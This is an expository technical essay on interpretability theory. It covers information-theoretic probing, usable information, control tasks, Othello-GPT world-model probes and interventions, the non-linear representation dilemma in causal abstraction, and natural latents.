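Five years before this theorem, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same states, reasoning that there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible states.

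Let S be a sentence, R = r(S) its states, and T a linguistic property such as the part of speech of one of its words. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function to a variable cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Since R is a function of S, and S is a function of R,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; r⁻¹(R)) = I(T; S).

So the sentence and its states carry the same information about T. ∎ The result also holds for properties that the sentence only partly determines, such as whether "duck" is a noun in "I saw her duck".

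Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if probing means estimating mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which represents each word by the same numbers in every context. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, because they assume that BERT's states determine the word. They attribute the lower estimate to limited training data. The experiment therefore measured what their probes could learn from the available examples, and they recommend that future work define this "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

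### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the readouts that someone may use. Let V be a family of readouts, each of which turns a value of F into probabilities for the values of C. The remaining uncertainty about C is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve,

H_V(C | F) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(C | F)],

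where f(C | F) is the probability that f gives to the correct value. Let H_V(C) be the same quantity when the readout must ignore F, which V has to allow. The usable information is

I_V(F → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | F).

If V contains every readout, this is ordinary mutual information. Adding readouts to V never raises H_V(C | F).

The two fair coins show how mutual information and usable information can differ. Let F be the pair (Y, Z), with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let C be 1 if the faces differ and 0 if they match. C is recoverable from F, so the mutual information is one bit. Let V contain only logistic readouts, which compute a score aY + bZ + c and turn it into a probability that rises with the score. The average score is the same over the two states with C = 1 as over the two with C = 0. Since the loss is also convex, no such readout does better than giving every state a probability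 of 1/2, so the usable information is zero.

Suppose the network also computes the product YZ. The score Y + Z − 2YZ is 1 when the faces differ and 0 when they match, so a logistic readout with large enough weights comes as close to perfect as we like. The usable information is now one bit, but the mutual information has not changed, because YZ is a function of Y and Z. A network's later layers can therefore make a concept more usable without adding information to what is in the prompt.

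Restricting V also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple enough families, the error of an estimate from n examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

### Counting what a linear readout can do

In 1965 Thomas Cover popularised a count of the labellings that a linear readout can produce. The readout labels each of N points in d dimensions "yes" if a weighted sum of its coordinates is positive, and "no" otherwise. Suppose any d of the points (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent. Let L(N, d) be the number of different labellings of the N points that the readout can produce as its weights vary.

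Add one more point. Each of the L(N, d) labellings extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some weights that produce it give the new point a score of zero, since a slight change can then make the score positive or negative. Requiring a score of zero removes one dimension, so L(N, d − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence

L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1).

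One point has two labellings in any dimension, and in one dimension any number of points has two. Repeating the step from these starting values gives

L(N, d) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + ... + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. ∎

Giving the readout an adjustable threshold has the same effect as adding a dimension. If the four outcomes of two coins are placed at the corners of a square, the readout can then produce L(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It cannot produce "the faces differ" or "the faces match".

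For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹³⁹, or 2⁴⁶², labellings that a linear readout can fit without a free threshold, and about 2⁴⁶⁵ with one. The refinement test accepts all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings because the points are distinct. Without a free threshold, a linear readout fits a random labelling with probability about 2⁻⁵³⁸, so a perfect fit to a concept chosen in advance is very unlikely to be luck.

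However, when N is at most d, the formula gives 2ᴺ, so a linear readout can produce every labelling. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so if the states of 4,000 training prompts are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels on them perfectly. In that case, only the probe's accuracy on new prompts is evidence about the concept.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can learn an arbitrary concept. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy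 on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved this largely by memorising. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only reflect that the word is easier to identify from that layer.

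Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when people have to memorise words too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The control task's random tags depend on the word's identity, which a model's activations contain, so a high control score partly reflects the activations.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than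 the controls' by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Encryption and the cost of recovery

Most concepts cannot be computed by any readout of reasonable size, linear or not. A probe with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 settings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, so there are 2^2,500,000,000 yes-or-no concepts on them. All of these concepts are recoverable, but the probe can compute only a minute fraction of them. Most of the others assign yes or no to prompts in no apparent pattern, and nobody would want to recover them.

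Encryption makes even simple concepts computationally hard to recover. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but decrypting it requires the private key. Let Ω be a set of long messages, let F be the encrypted message, and let C be the message's topic. Different messages have different encryptions, so C is recoverable from F whenever the message determines its topic. Encryption doesn't change the mutual information with the topic, but a reader without the private key has almost no usable information about it.

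Nobody has proved that this difficulty is real. Cryptography relies on the conjecture that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to invert. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, which would settle a well-known open problem in computer science. Nobody has published a fast way to break large RSA keys on an ordinary computer, but there may be one.

Simple encryption fails if there are few possible messages, because an attacker can encrypt each one and compare the result with the ciphertext. SIPIT uses the same method on one token at a time.

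Nikolaou and colleagues write that a probe's failure is not caused by missing information. This follows from their theorem for concepts that the prompt determines. But the theorem doesn't limit how hard it is to read such a concept from the activations, so the concept could be as hard to read as an encrypted message.

### Is the choice of readouts arbitrary?

Usable information depends on V, the family of allowed readouts. For the two coins, it is zero with logistic readouts and one bit with readouts that have a hidden layer, and the definition favours neither family. Pimentel and colleagues regard limits on the probe as artificial. They point out that the number of layers is a poor measure of complexity, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is large enough.

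Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that choosing V means stating a hypothesis about how the network encodes a concept. Hewitt and Christopher Manning, for example, had earlier proposed that distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree match squared distances between the network's states for those words after a linear transformation. An experiment can refute this hypothesis, even though it could never show that an injective network lacks the sentence's grammar.

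A second reply replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A more complex probe does better on this measure only if its predictions save more bits than its description adds. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers still have to choose a family of probes and a way of encoding them.

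In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) limit the data instead. They plot how well a learner that starts with no knowledge of the activations predicts a concept after n examples, as a function of n. With very few examples, the learner predicted worse using BERT's states than it would have by ignoring them, because it overfitted. As n grows, the measure approaches the usable information for the learner's family of readouts, or the mutual information if that family contains the true relationship. At any finite n, the result still depends on the learner's initial assumptions.

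All of these proposals still require a choice of V, but they make it explicit. A claim of usable information is incomplete without V, just as a claim of almost-sure refinement is incomplete without a distribution. Comparisons between layers are less sensitive to the choice if the same family is used throughout. With linear readouts, Hewitt and colleagues found that ELMo's first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than its initial word representations did, and its second layer gave 0.16 bits more. When they also gave the probe those initial representations, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the two layers was therefore information that the word alone supplies.

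The natural choice of V for studying what a network itself could do with a concept is the set of functions that its later layers can compute. The network may still not use a concept that these functions can recover.

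## An Othello network's picture of the board

One of the best-known tests of whether a network uses a concept involves Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

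In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. They never gave the network the board, the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version, trained on about 110,000 expert games, had an error rate of 5%.

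To check that the network had not just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The list of moves determines the board, so by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the board is recoverable from the activations of almost every network of this design, even before training. The theorem does not show how easily the board can be read from the activations or whether the network uses it.

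### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Probe with one hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Training the network barely changed the linear probe's accuracy but greatly improved that of the probe with a hidden layer. The hidden-layer probe was therefore not simply computing the board from whatever a random network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

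### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the concept instead of the probe. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" (called "theirs" here) if it belonged to the opponent. These are their best accuracies on the network trained on random games.

| Concept | Probe | Accuracy (%) |
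|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

An occupied square has four possible states, depending on whose turn it is and the colour of the disc.

| State | Turn | Disc | Relation to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | mine |
| 2 | black | white | theirs |
| 3 | white | black | theirs |
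| 4 | white | white | mine |

The partitions are

Colour = {1,3 | 2,4}, Relation = {1,4 | 2,3}, Turn = {1,2 | 3,4}.

Neither colour nor relation refines the other, because colour groups states 1 and 3, which relation separates, and relation groups states 1 and 4, which colour separates. But relation and turn together identify the state, so colour can be recovered from their join. Relation can likewise be recovered from the join of colour and turn. If the square may also be empty, the meet of colour and relation is "occupied or empty", the only distinction that both make.

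These partitions have the same structure as those in the two-coin example, with colour as the XOR of relation and turn. A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from its two inputs, but a probe with a hidden layer can. So if the network stores relation and turn along separate directions and has no separate direction for colour, a linear probe should fail on colour and one with a hidden layer should succeed.

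The size of the linear probe's failure also fits this. About 47% of squares are empty, averaged over a full game. A probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed each disc's colour with a coin toss would be right about 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 73% of the time, close to the linear probe's 75%.

Labelling squares as mine, theirs or empty also suits the task, because these labels alone determine which moves are legal. Someone who knows the colours instead also needs to know whose turn it is. They can usually work this out from the number of discs on the board, since each move adds one, but not reliably if a player has missed a turn. Nanda and colleagues remark that black and white may seem sensible categories to a person without being the sensible ones for the network.

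### How much of the board is easy to guess?

An accuracy of 75% is lower than a much simpler method achieves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted each square without using the network, from a summary that includes whether anyone has played there, which player did so and how long ago. This amounts to knowing the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. These predictions were 80% accurate when squares were labelled black, white or empty, and 81% accurate when they were labelled mine, theirs or empty.

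Garg's linear probe for colour scored 74%, below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. This result is much stronger evidence that the activations encode changes in disc colour.

The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it with similar internal features.

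### Changing the board inside the network

A probe might read the board from information that the network doesn't use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises this possibility for Othello-GPT and explains how interventions can test it. If the network uses this information, changing the activations so that the probe reads a different board should change the predicted moves to match that board.

Li and colleagues altered the network's representation of the board one square at a time. Starting from a middle layer, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from, say, white to black. They repeated this at each later layer, then looked at the network's predictions for the next move. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

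Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it, when judged against the altered boards. Each wrong move in the top N counts as two errors because it also leaves out a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

The researchers then tested the intervention on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. It reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the right moves for these boards by memorizing games that led to them.

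Nanda and colleagues needed only addition. If x is the list of activations at a layer and p is the probe's direction for, say, "this square is mine", they replaced x with

x′ = x + αp,

where α sets the strength of the push, and did the same at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Erasing a disc, by pushing towards "empty", gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

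In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used the same method on networks that had each learned two games. In one variant of Othello, the player removes trapped discs instead of changing their colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could change the network's picture of the board in this variant almost as well as probes trained on the variant itself.

In another pair, the rules were identical but one game used scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. Rotating one set to best match the other at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. A rotation doesn't change the partition of the activations or what a linear probe can recover from them.

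### Recoverable but unused

Let F be the activations at some layer, C the concept and Y the network's output. The rest of the network computes Y = k(F). F refines C if C = g(F) for some function g. This condition doesn't involve k, so C would be just as recoverable from F if we replaced k with a function that uses none of the information g relies on.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which one neuron is added to a layer of a language model. The neuron has no outgoing connections, and its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. A probe can read gender perfectly from this neuron, but changing the neuron's value cannot change any output.

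A network can also use only part of its picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network first updates its picture of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network often doesn't follow this order late in the game. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and this becomes more common as the board fills up.

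Yet when they changed the board in positions after move 30, the error count was only 0.11, compared with 1.99 without intervention. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, perhaps including shortcuts for nearly full boards. An intervention can show that a concept affects the output without showing that the output always depends on it.

A refinement test in the other direction can detect some of these shortcuts. If the network's predictions depended only on the board and the turn, two lists of moves that led to the same position would always produce the same predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found exceptions in the network trained on expert games, which can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games did not show this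 fault.

Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also identify moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that only the opponent could legally make. Nobody has yet tested whether the network uses these concepts. Cao and colleagues leave for later the question of whether pushing the activations along these directions would make the network break the corresponding rule.

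### Passing an intervention test with a lookup table

Interventions can also give misleading results. Suppose we think a network solves a task by following an algorithm with an intermediate variable v. To test this, we take two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base but give v the value it has on the source. We then make the corresponding swap in the network's activations and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

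Since v may be spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations. They swap some of the resulting numbers, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the outputs agree as often as possible, and usually restricts φ to rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions.

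1. There are countably many possible inputs.
2. At every layer, different inputs have different activations.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

Then some φ makes the algorithm pass every such test in which the swapped values come from actual inputs. So any network that solves a task implements, in this sense, any algorithm that solves it.

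If a layer has at least two neurons, we can construct φ directly for a single variable at that layer. We divide the output of φ into two parts, then choose a different point a(v) in the first part for each value v of the variable and a different point b(x) in the second for each input x. The pair (a(v), b(x)) represents input x with the value v swapped in.

If v is the value that x already has, we let φ⁻¹ send the pair (x, v) to the network's actual activations for x. These are different for different inputs by assumption 2, and they give the right output by assumption 5. For every other pair, we choose activations that no input produces and that lead to the output the algorithm gives after the swap. By assumption 3, the network can produce this output. If the output scores strictly higher than every other and the later layers are continuous, all sufficiently close activations give it too,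 so there are uncountably many to choose from. There are only countably many pairs, so we can use different activations for each.

This matches countably many points on one side with countably many on the other. The points left over on the two sides are equally numerous, so we can match them in any way we like to complete φ. Every swap of v now gives the output that the algorithm requires. ∎

This φ is a lookup table of the answers to every test. Like its counterpart g, which can recover any concept from injective activations, it reveals nothing about how the network works.

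The assumptions are fairly mild. Text inputs are countable, and assumption 2 is injectivity, which has already been established for almost every transformer. Assumption 3 can fail if a model's vocabulary is large compared with its number of neurons, although the paper cites evidence that language models can in practice produce all their outputs.

### What the trained maps could do

The theorem establishes that φ exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", with the answer "Juana". The algorithm's variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

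With a complex enough non-linear map, the algorithm matched language models with random parameters on 100% of swaps, although these models cannot do the task. This case violates assumption 5, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout this model's training, whereas a linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

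Non-linear maps can therefore pass the intervention test even on networks that have learned nothing. But some networks may store concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Choosing readouts for usable information raised the same difficulty, and testing by intervention does not remove it.

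### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is to test the map on new cases, because a lookup table cannot handle inputs it does not contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did badly. But their maps often worked on unseen examples similar to the training data, so an ordinary held-out test is not enough to rule out a spurious match.

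*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that we should treat "implements" as a weaker claim. Even a very contrived map lets someone control the network's output in the way the algorithm describes, which is a real fact about the network. A good explanation should also predict the network's behavior in unfamiliar situations, which requires the map to follow distinctions that the network itself makes. For example, if a model compares prices by a general method, the explanation should still work when the prices change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

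This separates two easily confused claims, but it doesn't explain how to recognise the right map in advance. Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve that problem, as the 2026 paper shows with the neuron that has no outgoing connections. Let u be that neuron's value, and let s be a quantity that the network uses to choose between "is" and "are", choosing "are" when s is positive. The value of u is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Suppose s is −0.5 for both, since both are singular.

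Now rotate by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates z = (u + s)/√2 and w = (u − s)/√2. Take z from "the woman" and w from "the man". Converting back gives

u = (z + w)/√2 = 0 and s = (z − w)/√2 = 0.5.

The output changes from "is" to "are" because the rotation has moved a difference in u, which the network does not use, into s, which it does use. The network has no rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the change makes it look as if it does.

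Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, and prove that linear maps can create one whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs clearly enough and another that controls the output. They found examples in real models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation appeared to locate the variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition. When they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This strongly suggests that the model does not need those dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

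Researchers disagree about how to identify such cases. Makelov and colleagues earlier argued that an intervention is misleading if it relies on a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction. The 2026 paper instead objects to combining two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation, but it acknowledges that this independence is hard to define. *Position* (2026) proposes that researchers at least state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that a match between network and algorithm survives intervention.

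These objections apply less to the Othello results than to a map trained to pass the test. Li et al. and Nanda et al. trained their probes only to read the board, then found that they could use the same probes to change the predicted moves. The effects matched the rules of Othello across many squares and positions, including boards that no game can reach, which makes it less likely that the probes' directions affected the output for some unrelated reason.

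## Two models with the same predictions and different hidden variables

Bob models the earlier pair with the fair bit X as the original and Y as a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. Alice models both X and Y as noisy copies of the hidden bit from Wyner's measure. The two models give every combination of X and Y the same probability, so no amount of data on the pair could settle which model is right. But Alice's hidden bit is not a function of Bob's original, because the two bits differ about once in 200 cases.

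The philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued that theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. In practice, though, different learners' concepts often match. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they did not already divide up the world much as adults do. Separately trained neural networks also often develop similar internal representations.

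Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a match. (In statistics, a "latent" is a hidden variable.) In the Othello experiments, researchers could examine the network's activations, but here Alice has to choose her variable without seeing Bob's. She wants it to be a function of whatever variable he uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probability model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model also contains a hidden variable A, and Bob's contains a hidden variable B. The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ is the same in both models.

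A variable B mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given B:

P(x₁, x₂ | b) = P(x₁ | b) P(x₂ | b).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, meaning that one roll is evidence about the next only because it is evidence about the bias.

A variable A is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches from a photograph of a red bicycle, the bicycle's colour is at least roughly redundant. A natural latent is a variable that mediates and is redundant.

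If the six states are equally likely, the two gauges on one machine have an exact natural latent, which is the answer to "is the state at most 2?". This answer is the gauges' meet, and their redundant variables are the functions of it. The gauges are also independent given the answer, so it mediates between them. The noisy copies have no exact natural latent, because their only redundant variables are constants and a constant does not make X and Y independent.

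### Every mediator determines every redundant variable

If B mediates between X₁ and X₂, and A is redundant and takes countably many values, then A is a function of B with probability 1.

To prove this, take a value b of B that has positive probability, and any value a of A.

1. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Both of these equal A. The probability that both equal a is therefore P(A = a | b), and by independence it is also P(A = a | b) × P(A = a | b).
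3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given b each value of A has probability 0 or 1. These probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Let g(b) be that value. Then A = g(B) with probability 1. ∎

If B is continuous, the same argument works for almost every b.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables are both mediators. Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

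If A is redundant, the guarantee follows from the result above. For the converse, note that X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left for X₂ to tell us about it. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his hidden variable, in which case A must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. Hence A is redundant. ∎

The assumption that A mediates matters because a constant is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing about how X₁ and X₂ are related.

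If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other, so the two differ only in the names of their values. A natural latent is also the coarsest mediator and the finest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell informally expect many kinds of mind to converge on natural latents for these two reasons, though this is not part of the theorem. A system with limited capacity has reason to keep only what it needs to predict one observable from the other, and a system that must still work if it loses an input has reason to track information that its other inputs also reveal.

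### Two batches of coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow for errors, measured in bits. Let m be the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still have given B, written I(X₁;X₂ | B). Let r₁ = H(A | X₁) and r₂ = H(A | X₂), the conditional entropies that measured approximate recovery in the diamond example. Then

H(A | B) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂.

Wentworth and Lorell prove their version with diagrams of how variables depend on one another. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a more compact algebraic proof. One way to derive the bound takes two steps. First, splitting the uncertainty about A into what X₁ removes and what it leaves gives

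H(A | B) = I(A;X₁ | B) + H(A | X₁, B) ≤ I(A;X₁ | B) + r₁.

Second, X₁ can tell us no more about A alone than about A and X₂ together, so

I(A;X₁ | B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | B) + I(X₁;A | X₂, B) ≤ m + r₂. ∎

Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times and records that median too. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let B be the bias, X₁ and X₂ the two batches of flips, and A the median of X₁.

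The batches are independent given the bias, so m = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so r₁ = 0. The second batch nearly always has the same median, so r₂ is small, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that it is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. The probability of a bias in that range is 0.06, and the uncertainty about the median there is up to one bit.

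Their general bound uses the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, as they suggest in an exercise, gives 0.058 bits. The true value of H(A | B) is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because knowing the bias exactly is better than estimating it from the other batch.

### The temperature of a gas

In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Each region contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates almost always agree closely, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates, because molecular collisions are chaotic. Once we know the temperature, the exact arrangement of molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the arrangement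 in the other.

Bob might know nothing about temperature and instead describe how every molecule between the two regions moves. If his description accounts for everything the regions have in common, the temperature must be approximately a function of that description. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post, uses pressure and temperature together as the natural latent. In a sealed container with a known amount of gas, temperature is enough because it determines the pressure.

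Observables can also be separated in time. If a particle bounces around in one of two sealed chambers, its position soon becomes unpredictable, but it never changes chamber. The chamber is a natural latent between the particle's state now and its state much later. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same of any conserved part of a system's state when the rest is soon scrambled.

### How close to natural is close enough?

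An exact natural latent exists only when the meet carries all the mutual information, which is rare. Approximate natural latents are more common. For the noisy copies, X mediates exactly and Y leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about X. The rare error that makes their meet trivial makes X only slightly less natural.

The coin example is harder. Carol's two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information. The median is nearly redundant but a poor mediator, since the batches still share about 2.9 bits given the median. If Alice recorded the bias more finely, as one of 16 equal intervals of its range, each batch would leave about half a bit of uncertainty about the interval, and the batches would still share about half a bit given the interval.

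This trade-off remains however long the batches are. Longer batches allow narrower intervals, but combining two equal batches always makes the estimate about 1.4 times as precise as one batch does, so each batch contains information about the bias that the other lacks. The errors do shrink relative to the information the batches share, because that information grows with batch length. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, but the approximation is good only in this relative sense.

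*Natural Latents: The Math* concludes that two single flips of a coin with unknown bias have no good approximate natural latent. If all biases are equally likely, the flips have only 0.08 bits of mutual information, so a constant satisfies both conditions to within 0.08 bits. But the constant explains none of that mutual information. An error in bits therefore means little unless we compare it with the mutual information of the observables.

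Too much precision also causes trouble. Suppose Alice uses the exact total number of heads in the two batches instead of the bias. Someone who knows that total and sees the first batch can work out how many heads the second contains, so the batches are far from independent given the total. The total therefore fails as a mediator, although it gives an excellent estimate of the bias, which does work as one.

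### What Alice and Bob must already share

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. For example, a picture might have four pixels, where the top two always match, the bottom two always match, and the two rows are independent. If Alice compares the left half with the right half, the natural latent is the pair of colours, one for each row. If Bob compares the top half with the bottom half, the halves are independent, so a constant is a natural latent. They agree on the probability of every picture, but Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's. Alice and Bob also need common observables, which rival physical theories may lack.

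The theorem also assumes that Bob's variable accounts for everything the observables have in common. Suppose a neural network predicts the right half of a picture from the left half. The activations of one layer mediate between the left half and the prediction only if no connection bypasses that layer.

The two models must also make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post by Wentworth and Lorell, considers agents whose predictions are only approximately the same. For example, suppose Alice is certain that X₁ and X₂ are the same random string of 1,000 bits, so the string is a natural latent in her model. Bob gives this possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise expects two independent strings, so a constant is almost exactly a natural latent in his. Their predictions differ by only 50 bits, measured by the relative entropy of Alice's distribution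 with respect to Bob's, but none of Alice's 1,000 bits can be recovered from Bob's constant.

Readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raised two doubts: whether agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this particular way, and whether concepts ought to survive every small update. The second doubt fits the example, because seeing two matching strings once would convince Bob that they were copies, and he would then need a variable for the string. But the guarantee still doesn't hold before he looks.

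Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows that g exists but not that it is easy to compute. For example, Bob could use an encrypted version of X₁, which mediates just as well as X₁. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Where the joint distribution comes from

Whether A is a function of B depends on how A and B vary together. Alice's model contains only A and the observables, and Bob's contains only B and the observables, so neither gives the probability that A has one value while B has another.

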